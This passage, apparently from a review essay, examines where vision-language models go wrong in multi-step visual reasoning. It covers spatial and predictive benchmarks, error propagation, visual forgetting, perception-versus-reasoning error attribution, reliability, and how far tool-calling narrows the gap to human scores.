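These models were small and are now old, so their scores don't describe current models, although the newer models in SpatialChain also made many mistakes on single relations. The method is still useful because testing a skill with only one wording of a question can badly overstate or understate it. However, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* points out that two conflicting answers show that a model made an error, but not which answer is wrong or why.

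### Other viewpoints and scenes that change

In *SpaceCast-Bench*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on what they call predictive spatial reasoning. A model sees photographs of a room, reads about a change, and answers a question about the result without seeing it. For example, the question may say that someone moves a bed 1.5 metres north and ask for the new direction from one object to another. The best model scored 58.0%, according to a November 2026 Chinese news report, Leiphone's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*.

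The 3,862 questions cover 182 indoor scenes. Twelve volunteers, who saw the same photographs and options as the models, averaged 87.2% across the 16 question types.

| | Scene unchanged | One object moves or disappears | Whole layout rotates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.1% | 45.3% | 69.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.8% | 43.2% | 66.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.9% | 33.7% | 22.8% | 34.0% |
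| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on similar questions | 76.7% | 54.0% | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Guessing | 23.8% | 27.0% | 27.4% | 25.9% |

The best model got a third of the questions wrong, even though none of them required prediction. Most questions require combining several photographs because no single one shows all the relevant objects, so the errors do not come only from misjudging depth in one picture.

The two strongest models did better at rotating the whole room than at moving one bed, although rotation sounds harder. This may be because rotation follows a simple rule. If the room turns 90 degrees clockwise, whatever was north of the chair is now east of it, so a model that has the original direction right only has to turn it by the same angle. Moving the bed 1.5 metres may or may not change its direction from the chair, depending on how far apart they were, so the model needs distances as well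 as directions.

Of the direction questions, the general-purpose models that Li, Su and colleagues compared did worst on those asked from an object's viewpoint, where the model must imagine being, for example, the lamp and facing the door. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 48.3% on these questions, against 53.9% on those asked from the camera's viewpoint. In unchanged scenes, Qwen3-VL-4B got only 6.0% of the object-viewpoint questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a consistent mistake such as answering from the camera's position. Training on similar questions raised its score to 88.8%.

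Giving models the original room's 3D data as text provided the strongest evidence about the cause. It raised the average score by 30.7 points for the proprietary models in the experiment and by 10.9 points for the general open-weight models. The models still had to work out the effect of the change themselves, so their main difficulty was apparently recovering the layout from photographs. AI-generated images of the changed room helped much less, partly because many were faulty.

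Training helped mainly on the kinds of questions used in the test. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 31.7 points on new rooms but only 4.6 on average across six other spatial tests, so part of its gain may have come from learning how to handle these particular questions. Six models that their developers had specially trained for spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, close to guessing.

### Comparing shapes and following lines

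Some spatial tasks are hard to put into words. In Berman and Deng's comparison task, a model saw an object made of two to six shapes, then a second picture in which the whole object had moved, turned or changed size. It had to say whether the object was still the same or one part had shifted on its own. Guessing would score 50%, and no model did significantly better when the parts touched. When the parts were separate, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by roughly 12 to 17 points, perhaps because they are then easier to list and compare in words.

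The tracing task showed a circuit board with wires running from numbered ports to between 4 and 10 components. The model had to name the component at the other end of one wire. When all the wires were the same colour, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 27%, compared with about 14% for guessing. A human tester scored 99.5%, but on an easier version with wires in five colours.

A model can avoid tracing a wire by noting its colour at the port and picking any component with a wire of that colour. With seven wires, each randomly given one of five colours, this shortcut would be right about 56% of the time. Models did best when every wire had a different colour, which makes tracing unnecessary.

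When the wires were all one colour, each extra crossing cut Gemini's odds of a correct answer by about 40%, and a longer distance to the component also lowered them. That pattern fits a model that attempts to trace the wires but often makes mistakes, though Berman and Deng could not rule out a more sophisticated shortcut. One possible cause of the mistakes is that the encoder processes the image without the question, so it has no information about which wire matters. *Vision language models are blind* suggests this explanation for the trouble many VLMs have with lines and shapes that touch or overlap. The tracing results date from spring 2025, and newer models may do better.

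### Which skill does more harm

Models from 2026 fail at spatial judgements much more often than at reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed people by 5.5 points on questions about text, while Gemini 3.5 Flash trailed them by 29.2 points on SpaceCast-Bench. The two tests differ in difficulty and in who took them, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. But layout was also the weakest category in Li, Wu and Chang's test of text, and giving models the missing information in writing improved their spatial judgements far more than their reading. Neither study included GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which may have narrowed both gaps.

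The harm an error does to multi-step answers also depends on how often it makes the final answer wrong. A single misread digit is probably worse than a single spatial error, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. A spatial error may not affect the answer, as when a model asked for a chair's color picks the wrong chair but both are brown. Suppose a model misreads text in 5% of questions and always fails as a result, and makes a spatial error in 25% but fails because of it only three times in five. Misreadings then ruin 5% of its answers and spatial errors 15%.

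These rates are invented, and the order could easily reverse for a task such as looking up serial numbers. A direct test would introduce one error of each kind into the same questions. For ordinary photographs, spatial errors probably do more harm, partly because they can affect which text a model reads. For example, a model that looks across the wrong street can name the wrong shop even if it reads the sign correctly.

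## Where errors begin in a chain of reasoning and how they spread

A model can give a wrong answer because of a single misreading, even if the rest of its reasoning is correct. In one question from Wang and colleagues' HopChain study, an astronomy diagram shows arcs at three heights, and the model has to identify the season that label C represents. A Qwen3.5 model correctly reasoned that the highest arc stood for summer, the middle one for spring and the lowest for winter. It then misread label C as pointing to the middle arc instead of the highest, and answered "spring" instead of "summer".

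Anyone who read this reasoning without seeing the diagram would probably accept it, because the conclusion follows from the steps. The only fault is a perception error, meaning that the model misread something visible. The model made a reasoning error when asked what percentage of a zebra's stripes were horizontal. It noticed horizontal stripes on the legs and rump but answered 0 because vertical stripes were more common. The correct answer was 50.

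### How much one misreading changes the answer

In another HopChain question, the model had to find the total number of dots on five ladybirds. The true counts are 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6, for a total of 19. The model counted 2, 4, 3, 6 and 7 and correctly added them to get 22. In a sum like this, each extra dot adds only one to the answer, and an overcount on one ladybird can cancel an undercount on another.

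Errors can grow much larger when later steps multiply the result. Wang and colleagues generated a training question about a picture of a black toy sheep and two dolls. The model must add the sheep's visible eyes (2) to the first doll's (0), multiply the sum by the number of letters in a printed title word (7), add 10 if the paper in the background has no text or 5 if it does, and multiply the result by the number of toys (3). The answer is ((2 + 0) × 7 + 10) × 3 = 72. The table shows the answer the model would reach if it made one mistake and did the rest correctly.

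| Mistake | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Counts eight letters in the title word | 78 |
| Sees text on the background paper | 57 |
| Overlooks one toy | 48 |
| Gives the first doll two eyes | 114 |

The last mistake changes the answer most, and it's an easy one to make, since dolls usually have two visible eyes.

Other errors don't change the final answer. In the censorship poster question described earlier, the model has to add 16 and 18 and find the chart slice closest to 34, which is the 32% slice. If it misread the 18 as 16, the sum would be 32, and the model would choose the same slice and still reach the right answer, 26.

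A mistake in the first step of that question is more serious. A wrong letter count would lead the model to a different slice of the chart, or to none. If it found a slice whose colour didn't match the book cover, it would have to answer 0 under the question's rules. An early error can therefore lead the model to look in the wrong place, even if it reads what it finds there accurately.

Later steps sometimes expose an earlier mistake. If no slice has the target percentage, the model has good reason to recount the letters. But no model backtracked when this happened in Berman and Deng's grid test.

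In the product model from earlier, every failed step ruins the answer, so six steps with a 5% chance of error at each give 74% accuracy. If one error in three is harmless, accuracy rises to 82%, so chains like the poster question can be somewhat more accurate than the simple formula predicts.

### Training on steps that depend on one another

Wang and colleagues took 20 wrong answers from each of their benchmarks and had annotators name the main cause of each. Perception errors were the most common, followed by reasoning errors. Missing knowledge and hallucination, where the model invents something, accounted for some of the rest.

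This sample includes 20 errors from each benchmark, even though the larger Qwen3.5 model got about 4% of questions wrong on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, and about 71% wrong on BabyVision. The breakdown therefore doesn't show how common each kind of error is among all the model's errors.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training questions rarely require a model to keep returning to the image, so they generated questions that do. Qwen3-VL-235B lists the kinds of object in a picture, and a segmentation program, SAM 3, finds each individual object. Qwen3-VL then writes a question about a group of three to six of these objects.

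Two kinds of link connect the steps. In one, the model can identify the next object only from what it has already found, as when a letter count determines which chart slice to read. In the other, the type of judgement changes, for example from reading a single sign to comparing two objects. Every question must contain both kinds and have a number as its final answer. Four people then solve it independently, and Wang and colleagues keep it only if all four give the same answer.

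Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3.5 models on existing mathematics questions, with and without 6,000 to 8,000 of the new questions for each model. In this method, the model attempts each question many times and is rewarded for attempts that end in the right answer. Because the steps in a new question depend on each other, a model usually needs correct intermediate readings to get the reward.

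Adding the new questions raised scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks for both models. The average gain was about 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. Some of the largest gains were on tests of chart reading and difficult visual puzzles. For example, the smaller model's score on CharXiv, a chart-reading test, rose from 69.0% to 73.1%. Scores also rose on five of six video benchmarks, although all the new questions were about still images.

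The researchers also trained the smaller model on shortened versions of the questions and compared average scores on five benchmarks.

| What the researchers did with the new questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Left them out | 68.5 |
| Kept only the last step | 64.3 |
| Kept only the second half | 66.7 |
| Used them in full | 70.4 |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the complete chain matters. But the score was lower with the shortened questions than without them, so something else may also have gone wrong. The last step of the sheep question multiplies "this total" by the number of toys, which makes little sense if the earlier steps are removed and the total isn't given.

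Short questions may also be too easy to learn from. The training method scores each attempt against the average of 16 attempts at the same question. If all 16 are right, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question. With a fixed number of training steps, easy questions take the place of more useful ones.

The errors that training corrected were similar in type to those the model made before training, with perception errors again the largest group. This suggests that training improved the model generally rather than fixing one weakness. The improvement seemed to be greatest in very long answers, where the larger model gained more than 50 points at one length. Its average gain was only about a point, so very few answers can have been that long.

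### Visual forgetting

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to work through a problem, but also more text to attend to besides the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning keeps helping as it gets longer, using the reasoning models R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. Two of their benchmarks, MathVerse and LogicVista, mainly require reasoning, while MMStar and HallusionBench depend more on seeing detail.

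The researchers interrupted the models at commas, full stops and line breaks and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, levelled off and then fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than two points below its peak, erasing most of the gain from reasoning.

Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's mistakes. It attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic, which leaves about 12% for missing knowledge. Many of the perception errors were "recoverable", meaning that the model gave the right answer if interrupted at some earlier point. The paper reports that 32% of perception errors were recoverable, but its introduction says that most were. The two would agree if the 32% were a share of all errors, because it would then be 59% of perception errors.

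Both figures probably overstate how often reasoning turned a correct reading into a wrong answer. An error counts as recoverable if any of several early answers is right, so a model that is guessing gets several chances. On a question with four options, four independent guesses include the right answer 68% of the time. The fall in average accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on choosing the best stopping point in hindsight.

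To explain the fall, Tian and colleagues measured how much of the model's attention went to the image as it generated text. In an example from Vision-R1, this share dropped steadily and became negligible by the end. They call this visual forgetting, meaning that the model comes to rely on the text it has already generated instead of the image.

Some decline in the image's share of attention is inevitable, because the model divides a fixed total among all the tokens in its context. If every token received the same amount, 1,000 visual tokens would get 91% of the attention after 100 text tokens and 20% after 4,000. The image might also matter less once the model has written down the relevant facts. A falling share therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has lost any information.

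In a better test, Tian and colleagues showed the models the image again at four points in the reasoning, or instead inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both immediately increased attention to the image and reduced the late fall in accuracy. Showing the image again worked better, and made the models about 1.5% more accurate than they were with ordinary reasoning.

A gain of 1.5% is too small to support Tian and colleagues' conclusion that visual forgetting is the fundamental reason why reasoning falls short on visual tasks, since most of the errors evidently remained. If the model misread the arrow in the astronomy diagram at first, a second look might produce the same misreading. The gain does show that some errors occur because the model forgets an image it could otherwise have read.

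Reprocessing the image also takes more computation, so the researchers developed a training method that makes models judge whether statements about the image are true at points throughout their reasoning. They report average gains of 2% to 4% over strong baselines.

Later evidence supports the idea that reasoning can drift from the image, but it is more encouraging about long reasoning. In HopChain, training that required models to look at the image repeatedly helped most when answers were very long. Wang and colleagues also cite *What does RL improve for visual reasoning?* (2026), which found that reinforcement learning mainly improves how models connect what they see to their reasoning and doesn't strengthen perception uniformly.

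*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark published in November, tests newer models with simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Across 18 models, extra reasoning improved visual perception far less than it improved answers about text and symbols. It still helped somewhat with pictures, so the decline that Tian and colleagues saw may be less of a problem in current models.

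Models can also reason too little, as Qwen3-VL-8B did when it skipped the intermediate steps on Sun and colleagues' arithmetic problems, which were shown as images. The best length of reasoning therefore depends on whether the difficulty is in working out the answer or in reading the image.

### Whether perception or reasoning fails more often

People find many ARC puzzles easy, but models score poorly on them, and researchers have often attributed the low scores to poor reasoning. These abstract puzzles seem at first to test only reasoning. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, a small block in one corner might show how far to rotate a green shape.

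Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the difficulty was mostly visual. They point out that the same puzzles become much harder for people too when printed as rows of numbers. In their experiment, a VLM first described each image without seeing the others, so the descriptions could not give away the rule. A VLM then used these descriptions and the original images to solve the puzzle.

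A model was significantly more accurate when it solved the puzzles in two stages, first describing them and then working out the rule, than when it solved them directly. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one worked out the rule, the pair did nearly as well as the strong model alone and much better than the weaker model alone. This suggests that many of the weaker model's errors began when it described the puzzles, not when it worked out the rule.

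Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute the gain from two stages entirely to better perception, which goes a little too far. The instructions told the model to describe objects, colours and shapes, which are often what the rule is about, so the descriptions may also have helped the model decide what mattered. Writing them also gave it more intermediate text to draw on. Even so, the weaker model's result is strong evidence that its main difficulty with these puzzles was perceiving them.

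The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. This method is sensible, but it is biased towards perception because perception comes first. For example, a model that misreads half of the puzzles and, independently, gets the rule wrong for half will fail 75% of them. Two-thirds of those failures would count as perception errors, although the model is equally bad at both parts.

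#### Separate models for seeing and planning

*SCOPE* (Hindsbo, Ehsani and Mishra, 2026) uses separate models for seeing and reasoning in a camera system, which makes the division between the two easier to observe. A language model receives an instruction such as "sweep the scene and count all cars" and decides where to point the camera and what to ask. A VLM looks at the image and reports back in words. *SCOPE* tested 19 combinations of small open models on 536 tasks in simulated city scenes.

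The combinations averaged 66.2% accuracy. Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, read the record of each failure and chose one cause from a list. When Hindsbo and colleagues counted every failure attributed to misreading or miscounting as a success, accuracy rose to 82.0%. Perception errors therefore accounted for 15.8 of the 33.8 points lost, or about 47%.

Fixing perception would probably help slightly less than the published estimate suggests, because some of the tasks with perception failures would have failed later anyway. The systems got about 79% of the tasks without a perception failure right. If fixing perception brought the other tasks to the same success rate, overall accuracy would also be about 79%, three points below the estimate.

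Accuracy on different types of task shows what the systems found difficult. The ranges are for the 19 combinations.

| Type of task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| One command to the camera | 97% | 100% |
| Several commands in sequence | 86% | 98% |
| Reasoning over several steps | 56% | 83% |
| Counting | 53% | 77% |
| Reading text | 39% | 83% |
| Comparing things | 27% | 57% |

Carrying out several commands was easier than reading one sign, so extra steps alone did not make a task hard. Difficulty depended more on whether a step required the system to see something accurately.

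The choice of planning model still made a large difference. Changing the planner shifted average accuracy by 6 to 12 points with the VLM family held fixed, while changing the VLM shifted it by at most 7. Weaker planners more often invented facts or asked about the wrong object, for example by asking about the "car" when the user meant the car on the right. Perception caused most of the remaining errors only when the planner was good. However, most of the VLMs were versions of one small model, Moondream, and a much better VLM might have produced a larger gain.

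#### When reasoning accounts for most errors

In *EXPLORE-Bench*, by contrast, 79% of the errors in a 100-item sample came from long-horizon reasoning, which means keeping track of many steps. Chance can't explain such a large difference from the studies above. Tests with long sequences give models many opportunities to lose track, just as tests full of small print give them many opportunities to misread.

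*V-REX* separates two abilities that can be lumped together as reasoning, planning which questions to ask about an image and following a given series of questions. A model might correctly answer every question it is given about a street but, when planning its own, leave out which way a shop faces. Another might plan the right questions but misread the image when answering them, and only this model would benefit from better visual perception.

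Perception errors made up 73% of errors on Humanity's First Exam, but its questions gave models few opportunities to make reasoning errors. Kelly and colleagues built each question from a seed that tested a single ability and could be solved without expertise. They kept only seeds that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the mix of questions reflects those models' weaknesses.

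*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, included an image. If perception errors occurred only on these questions, and models attempted every question equally often, image questions produced at least about twice as many wrong answers per question as text questions. Models were clearly worse with images, though by less than the 73% might suggest. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%.

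#### What an error label can hide

Labels are especially uncertain when a mistake could fit two error categories. In another HopChain example, three pictures show a blue car reversing into a parking space, but the model says it is leaving. The researchers call this a reasoning error, arguing that the model saw the positions correctly. But the model describes the wheels in the middle picture as "angling outward", while the correct answer describes a car backing in. The model may have misread the car's direction, which would make this a perception error.

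How errors are classified also depends on the available categories. SCOPE has separate labels for choosing the wrong tool, giving it the wrong instructions and failing to use it, while GPT-5 was limited to perception, logic and knowledge when classifying Vision-R1's errors. A wrongly aimed camera could fit several categories. A single label also can't show that a failed answer contained both a misreading and a bad inference.

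Changing one part of the system is more informative than counting labels. Descriptions from a stronger model greatly improved the weaker model's puzzle solving, just as replacing pictures with words helped GPT-5 in VisRes Bench. Both results indicate that perception was the main cause of low scores on those puzzles, although perception didn't explain the whole effect of greater difficulty in VisRes Bench.

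None of the error counts in these studies shows how the causes change as a chain gets longer. Perception could cause 80% of errors on both short and long questions, with accuracy falling only because longer questions need more readings. Or perception's share could shrink as the model more often loses track of results from earlier steps. To tell which is right, researchers would need to label errors separately for questions with two, four and six steps.

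### Right most of the time, but not every time

The top five models on Humanity's First Exam had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but averaged only 85.8% on the exam's strictest measure. That measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a closely related family correctly on every repeated attempt.

With four attempts per question, a model must give sixteen correct answers to pass a family. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, the model will pass only 61% of families. The actual score is much higher because errors cluster in certain families. If the model makes mistakes in about 14% of families and none in the others, a 3% overall error rate means that it gets about 21% of answers wrong in those families, or three or four out of sixteen.

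These models usually had the ability they needed. When one correct answer in four attempts was enough for each question, the top five passed every family. Kelly and colleagues measure unreliability as the difference between the score under this rule and the strict score. This difference ranged from 7.6 points for the best of the 18 models to 80.1 for the worst.

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led on the strict measure with just over 92%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. Astra still made at least one mistake in about one family of questions in thirteen, although the questions were chosen because people find them easy.

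Models also differ in consistency on harder images. Artificial Analysis gave models tools and three attempts at each of the 161 tasks in VIALS-AA, which uses scientific images. Each model solved a similar number of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026, got all three attempts right on 103 tasks, or 64%.

A model normally gets only one attempt at each step in a chain of reasoning, and it can't predict which attempt will fail. If errors are independent and any single error makes the final answer wrong, ten steps that each succeed 97% of the time give the right answer 74% of the time. If one of those steps resembles the questions that the model gets right only 79% of the time, the figure drops to 60%.

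## How far tool-calling narrows the gap to humans

Tools can help a model with steps it might otherwise get wrong. To measure how much of the gap to humans this closes, researchers need scores for the same model with and without tools, and a human score on the same test. OWLViz had all three for GPT-4o, and tool-calling gave mixed results, but that model is now old. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar comparison with four much newer models.

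### What a tool can repair

The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) groups visual tools by what they give the model. Some, such as text-reading programs, turn part of a picture into words. Others, such as croppers, reveal finer detail, and a third group marks up the picture to help with reasoning. The 13 tasks in *TIR-Bench* (2025) call for many of these operations, including rotating a picture, raising its contrast and adding lines to it. These operations can't supply facts that aren't in the picture, so agents usually also have web search, along with a code interpreter for calculations.

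One task in *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these tools. A user renovating a home wants to know what new flooring will cost. The agent has to match a style of flooring across several pictures, check which room it is for, look up the product online, and work out the price from the size of the room and how much each pack contains. Cropping can help the agent match the pattern, search can help it find the product details, and code can help it calculate the price. But if the agent matches the wrong flooring, it will calculate the price of the wrong product.

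Some weaknesses are much easier to repair than others. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 19 models on 680 problems, with and without 32 operations from OpenCV, an image-processing library. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro when it wrote code to carry out the operations.

| Type of problem | Questions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading degraded text | 50 | 54% | 74% |
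| Finding details in rotated or flipped pictures | 45 | 51% | 62% |
| Measuring colours | 90 | 38% | 50% |
| Reading charts | 100 | 51% | 60% |
| Measuring size, position or shape | 105 | 46% | 54% |
| Geometry | 110 | 35% | 42% |
| Spatial relations | 45 | 53% | 56% |
| Seeing through haze or poor light | 50 | 42% | 38% |
| Counting | 85 | 42% | 36% |

Tool-calling led to ten more correct answers on degraded text, but two fewer on hazy pictures and five fewer on counting. Those losses are small enough that they could easily be chance. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a single operation can turn a sideways picture upright, while counting overlapping objects takes a program that separates them correctly, and the settings that work for one picture may fail on the next.

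### New ways to fail

An agent may never call the tool it needs. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualToolBench, a set of 1,204 open-ended tasks in which models often need to crop, edit or enhance images. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, GPT-5 with extended reasoning called at least one tool in 99.5% of tasks, while some models did so in fewer than 20%. Leaving a tool unused is a mistake when the model needs it to be sure of the answer, but not when the model can already see the answer clearly.

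Choosing a tool is also difficult. Zhu and colleagues found that models relied heavily on a few familiar operations, such as zooming and rotating. In one case, a model drew circles and lines on a picture at coordinates it had guessed, so the drawing could only show the model its own guess. It hadn't first run an operation that would have found the right coordinates. In *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025), a test with 828 tasks and 14 tools, some models called tools that didn't exist.

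The inputs to a tool can also be wrong. A tool call is text in a strict format, and a misplaced bracket can make it fail. Invalid formatting made up 26% of the errors that Ashraf and colleagues recorded for GPT-4o and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini got only 4% of its final answers right, so its score may reflect formatting more than vision. A correctly formatted call can still contain a misread name. *MFCL Vision* focuses on this step, with 250 tasks that give the model a picture, a question and web search as its only tool.

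Scale Labs reports that 86.6% of GPT-5's valid tool calls succeed. If failures are independent, five calls in a row will all succeed only about 49% of the time, although an agent can often correct a failed call and try again.

A tool call that runs successfully can do more damage than one that fails, because the agent may trust a wrong or irrelevant result. Zhu and colleagues describe a model that took its answer from a tool's output without checking it against the picture, and so missed the correct target. In AgentVista, many failures began when the agent misidentified something in the picture and then searched for the wrong thing.

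A tool's output may also be accurate but hard for the model to use. For example, a depth estimator can return a map with a distance for every pixel, but *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* reports that models often fail to benefit from such raw maps. The paper argues that presenting the same information in a more language-like form would help more than extra tool calls or a larger model.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

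One photograph in Humanity's Sixth Sense shows a stop sign and a shop sign that reads "WAL-MART". GPT-6 Astra was asked whether the letter T would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. The model answered yes because the two line up in the picture, but the T isn't actually above the stop sign, so it would miss.

The test has 522 tasks like this, 288 with an image and 234 with a video clip. They are about what a scene implies but doesn't show directly, such as what happened earlier, what a person intends, or whether a diver can see a particular fish. Guo and colleagues call this intuitive visual reasoning. They excluded tasks that need only perception, including any whose answer becomes obvious in a sharp close-up, and tasks that need calculation or specialist knowledge. Cropping tools, calculators and web searches can therefore help less here than with small print or obscure facts,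 so tools may close more of the gap on other kinds of question.

Twenty annotators answered 93.1% of the tasks correctly. They were unsure about 63 tasks but still got 85.7% of those right. The task selection favours people, because Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of their 3,466 initial tasks and required every reviewer to agree on the answer to each one they kept.

GPT-6 Astra had the study's best score without tools, 53.6%. It scored only 6.6% without the image or video, so the questions can rarely be answered from their text alone. Scale Labs now ranks Gemini 4 Argon first, at 55.4%, but the margin of error is about four points, so the two models may be equally good.

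#### The same four models with tools

Guo and colleagues then ran four models on 388 of the tasks, using Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. The last column compares each model's gain with the gap between its score without tools and the human score of 93.1%.

| Model and harness | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 20.5 | 33% |
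| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 16.5 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 7.5 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 4.9 | 13% |

The human score covers all 522 tasks, and there is no separate human score for these 388. The smaller set seems about equally hard, since each model's score on it without tools was within two points of its score on the full test. The best result with tools, 59.3%, is therefore about 34 points below the human score.

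The Claude models gained much more than the OpenAI models, but this doesn't prove that they use tools better. Tools can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If a model's accuracy without tools is *a*, and tools fix a share *r* of its wrong answers but spoil a share *b* of its right ones, the gain is

*r*(1 − *a*) − *ba*.

With tools, Claude Opus 5 solved 112 tasks that it had failed without them, and failed 30 that it had solved. It therefore fixed about 42% of its failures (*r*) and lost about 25% of its successes (*b*). At these rates, Astra would gain only about five points from its starting accuracy of 54.4%, close to its actual gain, because it had fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose. Starting accuracy doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's small gain. It started lower than Opus 5, and at Opus 5's rates it would have gained about 23 points instead of 7.5.

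Some answers would have changed even without tools, since models vary from one attempt to the next. The amount of work also differed greatly between the two harnesses. The Claude models took a median of 72 and 57 steps per task and used 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens as without tools. In Codex, Sol took 18 steps and Astra 14, and they used at most about twice as many tokens as without tools. Part of the Claude models' gain may therefore come from longer reasoning. A comparison with equally long reasoning but no tools would separate this effect from that of the tools.

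With video, tools could also give a model frames it had not seen. In a 20-minute film, a man approaches a couple in a theatre box, and the question is what he notices. Without tools, Astra received at most 500 frames, or one every 2.4 seconds, and answered that the woman was looking at him through opera glasses. With tools, it made an overview of the film's first five minutes, found the scene, examined it at two frames per second, and saw that she had dropped her handkerchief. But extra frames can't explain all of the benefit, because tools helped Opus 5 more on still images (24.3 points) than on video (15.8).

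#### Depth errors that remained

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label the main cause of each of 8,573 failures by 24 models working without tools. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to missing or misreading something the scene implied, and 5% to reasoning. Perception errors can make up a large share even though the test excludes pure perception, because a model that misreads which way a fish is facing will also be wrong about where the fish will swim.

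They labelled the failures of the four models with tools in the same way. This table adds the four models together.

| Main cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentifying an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missing the decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudging size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misreading which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Taking an overlap in the picture for alignment in the scene | 102 | 101 |
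| Misreading motion or the order of events | 83 | 52 |
| Misjudging something invisible from its visible effects | 71 | 55 |
| Misreading intent, feelings or relationships | 49 | 35 |
| Reasoning errors | 47 | 56 |
| No definite answer | 3 | 5 |
| All failures | 944 | 759 |

Tools reduced every cause of perception error except mistaking overlap for alignment, which is the mistake in the question about the falling letter and is mainly an error about depth. Tools fixed about 24 of these 102 errors, but the model still made 101 with tools, at least 23 of them new. A crop is as ambiguous about depth as the original picture, so looking closer often gives the model no information that would correct its mistake. Errors about size, distance and fit fell, perhaps because a close-up can reveal useful cues, such as where an object touches the ground.

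In one case, close measurement made the answer worse. The question was where a light bulb hanging above a bald man would land if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered on all three attempts that the bulb would land behind him. With tools, the model enlarged the bulb and the man's head, calculated the bulb's position from the pixels and drew a vertical line down the picture. Because the line passed through his head, the model answered that the bulb would land on him. It considered that the bulb might be half a metre behind him, but misread the light on his forehead and dismissed the idea. The measurement located the bulb precisely in the picture but didn't show how far away it was.

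The gains on different kinds of task fit this explanation. The four models' combined accuracy rose from 34% to 65% on tasks about patterns, where the evidence is often visible, but only from 35% to 39% on tasks about what someone or something can reach. These figures are rough because there were only 17 pattern tasks and 21 reaching tasks.

### Other comparisons of the same model

VTC-Bench, AgentVista and VisualToolBench also compare models with and without tools. None of them lists a human score beside the models' scores, so they can show whether tools help but not how far models still trail humans.

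In VTC-Bench, models could either write code or call ready-made versions of the same operations.

| Model | Without tools | Writing code | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.4% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.5% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 44.6% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 31.6% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 36.0% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 35.1% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
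| Qwen3-VL-8B, non-thinking | 30.7% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

Nearly 80% of the problems are multiple choice. If each of those has four options, guessing would score about 20% overall, so the weaker models were not far above chance. Gains from tools were larger for most proprietary models than for open ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model must already perceive images well to benefit from tools, since it has to know where to crop and recognise a bad result.

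Each problem's reference solution has between 1 and 10 steps, with an average of five. Accuracy didn't always fall as models took more steps. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than its own average when it took more than two. The extra steps didn't necessarily cause the higher accuracy, because the model may have taken more steps on problems where its first results were promising.

Models mostly either used far fewer steps than the reference solutions, which Gemini 3 Pro drafted and people checked, or made many calls that didn't contribute to their answers. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.9 calls per problem, of which 1.2 contributed. GPT-5.2 averaged 13.2, of which only 2.2 contributed, and scored ten points lower than Gemini 3 Flash. A short chain isn't necessarily bad, since a model that can already read a blurred word doesn't need five operations to sharpen it. When Zhu and colleagues gave three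 models the reference solutions, scores rose only modestly, so choosing the right operations was not the only difficulty.

AgentVista separates the effect of search from that of image processing. It has 209 tasks, and these are the numbers that two models solved:

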